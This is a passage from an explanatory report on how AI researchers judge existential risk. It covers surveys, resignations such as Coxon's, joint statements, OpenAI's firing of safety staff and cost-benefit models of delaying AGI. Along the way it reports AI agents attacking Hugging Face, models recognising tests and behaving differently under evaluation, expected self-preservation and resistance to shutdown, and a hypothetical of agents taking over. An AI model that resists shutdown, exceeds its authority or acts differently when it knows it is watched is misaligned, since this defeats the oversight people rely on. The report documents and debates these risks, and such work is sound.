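O'Donovan and colleagues criticise Grace's survey for asking researchers to forecast catastrophes as if they had privileged knowledge of them. They instead asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted the 3,718 open-ended answers by hand. The most common worry was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and lost jobs (7.1%). Only 3.4% named existential risk. Of the respondents, 87% thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. In a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey of the British public, the figures were 57% and 28%.

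The team cites the 3% figure to counter the attention given to long-term, speculative risks. The figure does refute the idea that most AI researchers are preoccupied with extinction, but it includes only those who put extinction first. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance could reasonably be more worried about misinformation, which is already happening. The figure also depends on the team's categories. The team counted alignment and control (4.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) separately from existential risk. The three together come to as much as 8.4%, about the same as misinformation.

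The surveys agree fairly well that misinformation is the leading concern. When Grace and colleagues listed eleven possible developments over the next thirty years, 86% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 73% thought the same about dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses. AAAI's respondents also named misinformation more often than any other ethical challenge, at 75%. These are fears about what people will do with AI, so they support Nielsen's case for caution more directly than they support the argument about losing control.

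About half of the London sample (51%) agreed that AGI was inevitable, and 24% disagreed. Existential risk or alignment was the top worry for 5% of those who agreed, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Those who agreed were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. O'Donovan and colleagues cite another survey, of 2,352 AI scientists, in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public.

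### Controllable tools or uncontrollable agents

Field wanted to know why experts disagree so widely about the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, which Roman Yampolskiy has put at 99% and Yann LeCun at below 1%. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, and asked respondents how much they agreed with nine statements.

The answers formed two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. Others expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control. These beliefs were closely related to whether respondents wanted AGI. On a scale from 1 to 5, those who wanted it soon gave an average of 3.4 to the statement that "we can always just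 turn off our AIs if they behave badly", while those who never wanted it built gave 1.8. Much of the disagreement about whether to build AGI therefore seems to follow the disagreement about whether a capable machine would resist being turned off.

Respondents agreed more about professional duty. About 77% thought technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, even though 43% thought such risks were generally overstated. At least 20% must have agreed with both statements, which is reasonable, since a danger can be exaggerated and still need attention.

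Many respondents did not know terms used in AI safety research. Some 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that very different goals call for the same means, or knew only the name, while 21% knew it at least fairly well. Among those who knew at least fairly well what "scalable oversight" meant (methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% agreed that people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it.

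The evidence for this explanation is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. The correlation may also arise because people who are already worried are more inclined to read about the subject. Field's own experiment gives the explanation little support. Each respondent read a short, randomly chosen passage, such as Russell's summary of the alignment problem or a news story that didn't mention AGI, and opinions barely changed, though a few minutes' reading is not a strong test.

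Experts may also know an argument without knowing its name. About half of the respondents (51%) agreed that drives for self-preservation would emerge in advanced AI, far more than knew the term for the theory that predicts them. The comparisons between professions are especially weak because the group of safety researchers probably had only seven people, since Field's averages for them are all exact multiples of one-seventh.

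### Who declines to answer

A low response rate can change a survey's result considerably, but only if the people who reply differ from those who don't. For example, if 45% of respondents put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, but only 30% of non-respondents would do so, then with a response rate of 15% the true figure for everyone invited is about 32%.

Some researchers stayed out of Grace's survey because they disliked its premise. Thomas Dietterich, a former AAAI president who later served on the panel behind its 2025 report, read the questions and declined. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the questions didn't specify how extinction would happen. Critics also noted that some of the survey's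 funders had backed campaigns about existential risk and that the survey omitted the main AI ethics conferences.

Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, didn't answer her invitation to the survey, and suspected that such surveys mostly attract junior people who get less email. She may be right, but this probably had little effect on the main result, since Grace and colleagues found that seniority hardly affected estimates of extremely bad outcomes. They also paid participants and revealed little about the subject beforehand, to avoid hearing only from people with strong views. Only about 10% of respondents said they had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought more about the risks gave higher odds of disaster, so some bias towards alarm is still possible.

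The surveys may also miss people who leave AI because of its dangers, since they stop publishing and drop out of samples of recent authors. Employees of frontier companies, who are the most likely to build AGI, are hard to reach too. About two thirds of respondents to AAAI's and Field's surveys were academics, and 77% of the London sample worked for universities or research organisations. A public statement, such as the one that employees of AI companies signed in July 2026, can reach some of these people, but it counts only those who agree.

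### Whether builders of AI can forecast its effects

The wording of the questions affected respondents' answers about timing even more than their answers about extinction. Grace and colleagues asked one group when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and another when they would be able to do every job. A job is made up of tasks, so the dates should be close. In the combined forecasts, machines had a 50% chance of being able to do all tasks by 2047 and all jobs by 2116. For all tasks, the 50% point was 17 years away among respondents who named a year for a given probability, and 34 years away among those who gave a probability for a given year.

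The 2023 respondents expected AI to write a best-selling novel about 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems or solve a long-standing problem in mathematics. AI had done both mathematical tasks by the autumn of 2026. The respondents were forecasting progress in their own field, which should be easier than forecasting how that progress will affect governments, armies and labour markets.

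Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on questions about world events, have given lower estimates than AI experts. In a 2022 study cited by Grace and colleagues, the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. This doesn't settle who is right, because superforecasters have earned their reputation mostly on questions that resolve within a few years, and no one has a record of predicting extinctions.

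Short-term accuracy doesn't identify the better long-term forecasters either. Epoch AI compared predictions about AI progress in 2025 and found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. Dietterich doubts that most survey respondents analyze the risks carefully. Grace and colleagues accept that their respondents are not expert forecasters, but argue that knowing the technology puts them among the people best placed to make an educated guess. That is a good reason to take a median of 5% seriously as a sign of concern, but not to treat it as a measured probability.

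Repeated questions can at least show whether opinions are changing. In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* presented the eighth round of a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. This round was the first to repeat a question from the opening round in the summer of 2025. It covered the overall impact of AI on society, the arrival of AGI and METR's time horizons. These questions are about what the panel expects to happen, and a researcher who expects AGI soon may be trying to build it or may want others to stop.

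## Researchers who refused, left or signed warnings

Some people in computing have gone further than answering surveys by rejecting a line of work, leaving a job or signing a public warning. Several had spent years helping to build what they later opposed, and their reasons differ a good deal.

### Weizenbaum and tasks for people only

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote the chatbot ELIZA in the mid-1960s. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist by turning a user's statements into questions. If a woman typed that her mother took care of her, the program might ask who else in her family took care of her. ELIZA understood none of this, but people confided in it. Weizenbaum's own secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room while she used it. He was more disturbed when the psychiatrist Kenneth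 Colby and his colleagues suggested that a computer could one day treat several hundred patients an hour.

In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum argued that people should not give computers certain tasks, even if computers could do them. These included tasks that depend on respect and understanding between people, such as sentencing a defendant or treating a psychiatric patient. He also opposed projects that met no pressing need and could have irreversible side effects. He included speech recognition among these because he expected governments to use it to monitor telephone calls.

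John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", replied the same year in a hostile review, "An Unreasonable Book". He thought computer therapy would be moral if it cured people. He and Weizenbaum disagreed about whether anything besides the result matters. If a program would give a defendant the same sentence as a human judge, McCarthy's view implies that the defendant loses nothing by getting the program, while Weizenbaum's implies that the defendant loses the judgment of somebody who knows what it is like to be punished.

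Weizenbaum's objection doesn't depend on machines being hard to control, so no advance in alignment would answer it. But it applies to particular uses of general AI, so a country could build the technology and still keep it out of the courts. His example of speech recognition shows how hard it is to judge a technology early. Speech recognition has made mass surveillance easier, as he feared, but it also captions conversations for deaf people.

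### Joy's proposal to give up some research

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had written much of an influential version of the Unix operating system. In 1998 he talked to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected machines to overtake people within decades. Joy had thought of such machines as science fiction, but the conversation persuaded him that they might arrive in his lifetime. In April 2000 he published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*.

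Joy worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might be able to copy themselves. A nuclear weapon takes rare materials and a large industrial effort, and it explodes once, while an engineered organism might require only knowledge and a small laboratory, and then spread by itself. He proposed relinquishment, his term for no longer pursuing the most dangerous kinds of knowledge, and cited the American decision to give up biological weapons as a precedent. He could imagine one day being morally obliged to stop his own work on software, but he stayed at Sun for another three years.

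John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and the researcher Paul Duguid replied that Joy had extrapolated the technology and ignored society. Genetically modified food had also looked unstoppable until protests and regulation slowed it down. This is a good answer to Joy's sense of inevitability, but it also supports his case for restraint, because it shows that people can hold back a profitable technology when they want to. Kurzweil objected that only a totalitarian government could enforce a general ban on such research, and that the ban would also prevent cures. That problem is still unsolved for AI, since the same knowledge often has both beneficial and harmful uses.

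### Yudkowsky's change of sides

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who drew the map of possible minds described earlier, at first wanted to build superintelligence as soon as possible, and co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to do so. He believed that a machine much more intelligent than people would work out what was right and do it. In essays published in 2008, he recalled making a backup plan in case there was no moral truth for the machine to find, and realising as he worked on it that designers would have to give the machine good goals in any case. The institute began to work on how to do this, and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

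By 2022 Yudkowsky thought the problem was too hard to solve in the time available. In *AGI Ruin*, he says he is asking only for "a significant chance of there being any survivors", not for a perfect machine. He thinks the problem can be solved in principle, and that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. Without the textbook, researchers would have to learn from their mistakes, and he expects the first serious mistake with a superintelligence to kill everyone. In 2023 he called in *TIME* for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, with air strikes on rogue data centres if necessary. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

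One of their arguments is that a training process can produce minds that don't want what it favoured, just as evolution favoured people who had children, yet people invented contraception. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* replies that humans still want to have kids. Its author considers an extreme case where developers tell AI agents to prevent a takeover and let them do whatever they want. The agents could themselves take over and replace humans with puppets that praise them all day. Developers could trust these agents only if the agents kept following instructions in circumstances very unlike their training. The author thinks it at least plausible that ordinary training methods would achieve this.

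That casts doubt on the certainty in the book's title, but it isn't a reason to feel safe. Yudkowsky and his critic agree on what has to happen, and neither can test it in advance. The attack on Hugging Face by AI agents doesn't settle the matter either, because some agents behaved badly in unfamiliar circumstances and others refused to take part.

### Hinton and Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton was 75 when he left Google in the spring of 2023. In the 1980s he helped develop backpropagation, the method neural networks use to learn from their errors. In 2012 he and two students built the image-recognition network that led much of the field to take up deep learning. He told the *New York Times* that he had once expected machines more intelligent than people to be at least 30 to 50 years away, but no longer did. Recent language models had impressed him, and he had come to think that digital copies of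 a network, which can pool what they learn, might be a better form of intelligence than brains.

Hinton wrote that he had left Google so he could discuss the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company, and that Google had acted very responsibly. Google replied that it remained committed to a responsible approach.

His estimates of the danger have varied. *The Problem* quotes him as suggesting a 10% chance that AI will wipe out humanity within 20 years, and as saying in April 2024 that he actually thought the existential risk was above 50%. He has said that he gives lower figures to allow for the views of colleagues who are less worried. Governments would probably respond very differently to these two estimates of much the same risk.

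Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning who now works at the French research institute Inria, rejects every step of Hinton's reasoning. In an interview with *Libération*, published by Cerf (2026) in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, he describes Hinton as believing that people understand the brain, can reproduce it in silicon, and can then combine what many copies learn to get superintelligence. Jordan is right that nobody has shown that pooling knowledge produces superintelligence. But Hinton's comparison rests on a difference between computers and brains, and developers already combine what many copies of a network learn whenever they train a large model.

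Yoshua Bengio went through a similar change at about the same time. In 2003 his group in Montreal had published a neural network that learned to predict the next word, an ancestor of today's language models. He had known the arguments about losing control of AI for years without letting them affect his work. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, he began to think about what the technology would mean for his children and grandchild. In May 2023 he told the BBC that he felt "lost" over his life's work, and that he would have put safety ahead of usefulness if he had realised how fast AI would advance.

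Unlike Hinton, who was near the end of his research career, Bengio redirected his own. He led an international scientific report on AI safety and founded LawZero to build Scientist AI. Even Jordan makes an exception for him, because he "takes action" and works directly on safety. Bengio has also written about how hard it is for him and other researchers to accept that their work might do great harm. Researchers who have built careers on AI have a motive to underrate its dangers, so a warning from one of them deserves more attention than the same warning from someone who hasn't.

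### Coxon's resignation

Employees have also left one AI company to join or found another. According to ABC11's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI to start the company in 2021. They have presented it as the more responsible of the two. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in 2024 with a public complaint about safety and also went to Anthropic. Such people want AI built more carefully, but their departures can add a competitor to the race.

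Jacob Coxon, 27, announced his resignation from Anthropic in seven posts on X on 8 September 2026. He had spent about three years on pretraining research, mostly at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said that AI developers "earnestly believe" their technology could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. He also said that many executives and senior researchers softened their language for the press but told him in private that they were afraid.

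Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that he made a different complaint about each company. He thought many OpenAI staff had not understood how much was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but felt they had to build the technology first, because they trusted no rival to be as careful. The second complaint is harder for a company to answer, since telling staff more about the dangers might only make them more determined to be first.

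Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought both companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, and that private companies should not decide alone whether to develop such systems. He did not say that either company's safety work was fake. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he expected that it would eventually have to cut corners or skip steps in overseeing its models. He also described how fear of OpenAI and China, which he sometimes found excessive, helped people justify continuing.

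He finally left because of the combination of this pressure and models that were becoming harder to monitor. He told Axios that models often recognised that they were being tested and reasoned about it, which had become "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". Developers rely on tests to decide whether a model is safe to use, but a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would elsewhere.

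The resignation drew attention far beyond the industry. By 13 September the posts had 169 million views, 28 times as many as Leike's, according to the blogger paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026). Some members of the US Congress called for urgent action (Solender, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, 2026). Coxon was due to speak in October at a New York City Council hearing on a package of AI bills, alongside representatives of large AI companies, after the council's speaker asked him to appear (The Straits Times, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, 2026).

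### Colleagues who agreed and stayed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied on X that Coxon was right and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one.

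Hubinger's figure covers ten years, while Coxon was writing about the end of the current decade. paddo's summary changes Hubinger's estimate to one for "this decade". If a 10% risk were spread evenly over ten years, about four percentage points of it would fall before the end of 2030. Hubinger may not think the risk is spread evenly, but his figure alone doesn't support the earlier date.

Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team and was the first author of *The Persona Selection Model*, wrote a longer reply in a personal capacity. He agreed that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, perhaps within a few years, and said that more senior employees were generally more concerned. He thought companies continued partly for commercial reasons and partly because they believed less responsible developers would otherwise overtake them. He wrote that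 current methods can "nudge" AI systems towards better behaviour but cannot reliably align them. He described the plan, to the extent that there is one, as making each generation of AI good enough at alignment research to align the next generation better than people can align the present one.

The plan's success depends on small differences. Suppose each generation of AI corrects 90% of its successor's potential faults, and each successor, being more capable, has twice as many potential faults as the generation before. If the first generation starts with 100 and people correct 80, 20 remain. The second starts with 200 and the first corrects 180, so 20 remain again. The third starts with 400, and 40 remain. Each generation would have to be better than the last at finding faults just to keep the number from rising. An AI's own faults could also make it worse at finding faults in its successor.

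Marks called Coxon's thread "very worth reading" but didn't repeat its charge that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly, and Hubinger came close to contradicting that charge. Marks said he stayed because he hoped his safety research would make extinction less likely. The philosopher Carlsmith has also written about safety-focused people working at frontier companies. He left Open Philanthropy, which funds work on AI risk, to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models.

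Researchers deciding whether to leave have to guess what would happen without them. If someone less careful would take the job, staying does some good. If the company would struggle to replace a senior safety researcher, staying may help it build better safeguards, or may reassure customers and recruits enough for it to move faster. Coxon trained models to be more capable, so he had much less reason of this kind to stay. He and Marks could therefore have made opposite choices even if they agreed about every danger.

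According to paddo, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also said he agreed with Coxon far more than he disagreed, but then set out a plan under which the company would keep building.

### LeCun's opposing view

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio, and he is the only one of the three who is not deeply worried. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he had "zero concerns" about the year's incidents. He said the agents that attacked Hugging Face did "exactly what they've been asked to do", and that OpenAI had put them in leaky, badly designed test environments. He called such incidents "totally preventable" and said many AI companies lacked a basic understanding of cybersecurity.

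LeCun is right that the test environments were poor, and Anthropic's incidents also began with tests that its staff wrongly thought were offline. But OpenAI had asked its agents only to solve hacking exercises, and some of them recognised that they had no authority to attack another company. Better environments would prevent many such incidents, but the two sides disagree about whether they would contain a much more capable model.

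At a press event in Seoul on 12 October, LeCun gave more general reasons. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports that he called an AI takeover science fiction and opposed calls to slow down. He argued that AI advances gradually in many fields, so no superhuman system will suddenly appear and dominate people. He also argued that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft. Engineers made jets very safe partly by investigating crashes, a method that Yudkowsky expects to fail for AI.

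LeCun also said that current AI mostly reproduces what people already know, except in mathematics and software development. This exception weakens his argument, because AI research is largely mathematics and software. If AI exceeds human knowledge in those fields first, it could speed up its own development while remaining poor at most other things.

Yann LeCun also has a commercial interest in criticizing language models. His company, AMI Labs, is trying to build a different kind of AI that understands the physical world and predicts the results of actions, and he says language models are too limited for this. But he held similar views for years while he worked at Meta, which was building language models itself.

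### Four joint statements

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and use the time to agree on safety rules that outside experts could check. The letter called for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. No major lab announced a pause in response. Elon Musk signed the letter and started his own AI company the same year. Yudkowsky had declined to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. Researchers concerned with present harms, including Timnit Gebru, criticised it for focusing on imagined future AI.

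Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war but proposed no action. Hinton signed it after leaving Google. He had not signed the pause letter because he didn't want to criticise the companies while he worked for one. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also signed the statement.

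The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute released in October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The signatories did not say how to measure either condition. Hinton and Bengio signed, along with Prince Harry and the conservative strategist Steve Bannon, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not.

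*Pacing the Frontier* followed in July 2026. Only employees of frontier AI companies signed it, including Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI. The signatories warn that automated AI research could advance beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

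| Statement | What it asked for | Who signed |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A halt of at least six months in training models beyond GPT-4 | More than 30,000 people, including Bengio, Russell and Musk |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Global priority for reducing the risk of extinction | Hundreds of researchers, executives and public figures, including Hinton, Bengio, Altman and Amodei |
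| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | A ban on superintelligence until two conditions are met | More than 100,000 people, including Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry and Bannon |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Tools that would make a later slowdown possible | More than 1,100 employees of frontier companies |

The demands were strict when most signatories came from outside the companies and mild when company leaders signed, with no steady trend over time. An executive could sign the extinction statement and still approve a larger training run without contradiction. The Statement on Superintelligence would require the companies to give up a goal that some of them openly pursue, though in principle they could still build general AI and stop there. Anyone who expects general AI to improve itself rapidly would doubt that they could stop.

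In the 2026 statement, unlike the earlier ones, the signatories admit that their own companies are under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the means to slow everyone together. Slowing every company would require a way to check that each is complying, and nobody had built one. But Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the signatories do not ask anyone to pause or slow down now.

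Some signatories wanted more than the text requests. Marks says that many employees "desperately want to slow down" and that this was the intent behind the letter. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who had also signed the Statement on Superintelligence, compared the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that survival required slowing down together. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Nolan put the number of signatures at more than 1,300 by September, but because the signatories' aims differed, that figure can't show how many employees wanted an immediate slowdown.

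Signing was also fairly safe. Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the letter, according to Stan, and an employee takes little risk by agreeing with the chief executive. The letter is good evidence that concern about automated research had spread to the top of the industry, but weaker evidence of what people there would give up to act on it.

### The charge that warnings are marketing

When an AI company warns about its own product, it also implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to go public when Coxon resigned. Nolan reports that Anthropic was aiming for a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and OpenAI for one of more than $1 trillion.

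Jordan calls the companies' requests for regulation "theater". He believes they intend to carry on, want to control how governments regulate them, and will use their concern for humanity to excuse missed financial targets. He also thinks employees who resign enjoy the attention and claim to give up money when they already have their stock options.

That accusation only partly fits Coxon. He left Anthropic two months before any of his shares there would have vested, giving up a potentially large sum, and told Axios that he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. But he kept his shares in OpenAI, so he could still profit if warnings raise the value of AI companies. His accusation that OpenAI is gambling with people's lives could also lower the value of those shares.

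LeCun also dislikes the warnings but calls them "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". He and Jordan could both be right if the companies are trying to impress investors but are frightening everyone else. The journalist Brian Merchant doesn't believe that AI will exterminate humanity, but in *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'* (2026) he suggests that the idea may strengthen the movement against the technology companies. A company that wanted only to raise its share price would probably choose a message less likely to bring its critics new supporters.

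The charge of hype explains why a company might tolerate or even encourage warnings from its staff, but not why people with nothing to sell have given similar warnings, as Wiener did in 1960. Some evidence also suggests that the fear inside the companies is real. Forlini cites a *Financial Times* report that some staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute had sought counselling or taken time off because they feared their work could cause serious harm. LeCun regards this fear as paranoia, which implies that they are sincere but mistaken.

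### What insiders can vouch for

Sincere people can be wrong, even when they have information that outsiders lack. The essay *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People*, on the computer scientist Cal Newport's website, describes a former OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023 that the company was months from runaway self-improvement. Three years later, OpenAI was still employing human researchers.

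The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, suggests a sensible way to read such testimony. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he argues that some of what Coxon says is true, some is speculative, and Coxon is in a position to speak about only part of it. Marcus accepts that after three years inside the two companies, Coxon can report what their staff commonly think. Colleagues at both companies then publicly confirmed that part. Coxon also speaks from experience when he says that models recognise tests, and other researchers can check this by experiment.

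His claim that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, by contrast, depends on how governments, armies and rival companies would respond to machines that don't exist yet. Training language models teaches people little about that, though his job may have given him a better idea than most people of how soon such machines could arrive. Hubinger's 10% estimate has the same limits, even though he knows far more than most people about the state of alignment research. He can say with authority that his company has no plan for aligning superintelligence, but his estimate of the consequences is a personal judgment.

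Resignations are also a poor measure of how common a view is. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees and 2% of them find the danger intolerable. If one of those 100 people resigned publicly each month, the resignations would continue for more than eight years, even though 98% of the staff disagreed with them. Outsiders could also mistake silence for confidence, since worried employees may never speak in public if they need the salary or think they can do more good by staying.

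Researchers who speak publicly while employed may have to be careful. Carlsmith showed his essay about joining Anthropic to the communications staff of both organisations before publishing it, though he was speaking only for himself. Marks stressed that he wasn't writing on Anthropic's behalf. People who stay at a company and people who leave both have a motive to believe they made the right choice.

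### The three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside organisation that OpenAI had asked to examine it. Wang helped lead the company's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She had also coined the term "pacing", which *Pacing the Frontier* made popular.

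On 8 October Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter to three bodies that oversee or advise on safety at OpenAI. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they deny leaking information to a news site about a new kind of model that would be harder to monitor. They write that the leak damaged their own efforts to get rival companies to agree on limits for such models. They say Korbak tried to follow the rules for working with METR while OpenAI was still writing them, and that Balesni removed sensitive details from the material he shared with outsiders and kept his managers informed.

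Wang's case concerned access to an executive's email account, which the company had given her for recruiting. When she no longer needed the access, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department didn't, and the executive's messages kept appearing among her own. According to the letter, she opened a sensitive one by accident and reported this to the executive within minutes.

OpenAI, by contrast, says an investigation found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations. It did not link the firings to the Hugging Face investigation or to the researchers' communication with METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at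 OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Korbak says OpenAI told him in person, but not in writing, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR.

Outsiders can't settle this, because OpenAI has not published the specific violations and the researchers' account comes from people defending their own conduct. A company with dangerous technology does need to control its secrets, because careless disclosure could help thieves or rivals. But outside investigators can't find anything unless somebody talks to them. When a company dismisses that person without publicly explaining which rule he broke, whoever talks to investigators next has good reason to say less.

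Korbak and colleagues make this their main complaint. They write that former colleagues have become afraid to speak, and that if last month's normal conduct is now grounds for dismissal, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". They ask OpenAI to give outside auditors continuing access, ensure its models can still be monitored, and write clear rules for working with safety organisations. Writing those rules would take little effort, and they would help even if OpenAI was right to dismiss all three. Without them, the public will hear mainly from employees whose views suit the company and from people who have already left, whose knowledge of its models may be out of date within months.

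## How the risks are weighed against the expected benefits

A researcher can fear a catastrophe and still want to build general AI, because the expected benefits are also very large. Philosophers and economists have tried to calculate how much risk those benefits would justify, and how long people should wait for a safer machine. The acceptable risk they calculate ranges from about 1% to more than 90%, depending mainly on whose lives they count and what they assume AI would do for the people who survive.

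### What advocates hope for

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says he feels the urgency personally. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei himself survived an early cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago.

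Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects that superintelligence could cure every disease and reverse ageing, and could also help prevent wars and defend people against engineered viruses. About 170,000 people die each day, most of them from illness and old age. In response to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Bostrom writes that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it.

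These forecasts come from people who find the technology promising, one of whom sells it. Bostrom himself doubts that AI slightly weaker than AGI would quickly lower death rates, because new treatments must go through long trials and then reach patients worldwide. Superintelligence might shorten that process, but nobody can say by how much.

### What a year's delay would cost

About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.75% of the world's 8.2 billion people. As a simplified example, suppose that general AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone and would otherwise prevent nearly all of these deaths from the day it launched. Delaying the launch by a year would then lead to about 56 million additional expected deaths, or 0.7% of the people now alive (0.9 × 0.75%). The yearly deaths are multiplied by 0.9 because there is a 10% chance that a catastrophe would have killed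 those people anyway.

Safety research done during that year would also save lives, an average of 82 million for each percentage point it takes off the risk. Waiting therefore saves lives overall only while it cuts the risk by more than about 0.7 percentage points a year.

How long waiting remains worthwhile depends on the pace of the research. In the table below, researchers remove a fixed share of the remaining risk each year, and people launch AGI as soon as waiting another year would cause more deaths than it prevented.

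| Share of the remaining risk removed each year | Best wait if the risk starts at 10% | Best wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 15 years |
| 3% | none | 30 years |
| 10% | 4 years | 19 years |
| 50% | 3 years | 6 years |

The longest waits come when research moves at a moderate pace, because very slow research is hardly worth waiting for and very fast research is soon finished. Bostrom finds the same pattern in his more detailed model. Nobody knows which row describes the real world. Researchers can count alignment papers or failed tests, but they cannot measure how many percentage points a year of work takes off the chance of extinction.

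The example also helps explain why people who accept the same arithmetic disagree. If the risk is only 1%, as some optimists think, a delay of more than about 16 months would not be worthwhile even if it removed the risk completely. If the risk is 95%, nearly everyone who died during a year's delay would have died in the catastrophe anyway, so research would need to cut the risk by only 0.04 percentage points a year to justify the delay.

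### Bostrom's model for people now alive

Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The operation might kill the patient at once, but the disease will do so eventually. He thinks this is a better analogy than Russian roulette, in which someone who refuses to play is safe.

His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, he gives people an average of 40 more years. With it, he assumes they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which works out at roughly 1,400 years of life. If p is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

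(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any p below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the same calculation would give a limit of 33%.

The 97% figure applies only when the alternative is never building artificial general intelligence, so it is less reckless than it sounds. A patient who would accept a 97% risk of death rather than go without an operation should still wait a month for a surgeon whose patients die half as often. If people can choose when to build the technology, Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually a few years at most, unless the risk starts very high and safety research is slow.

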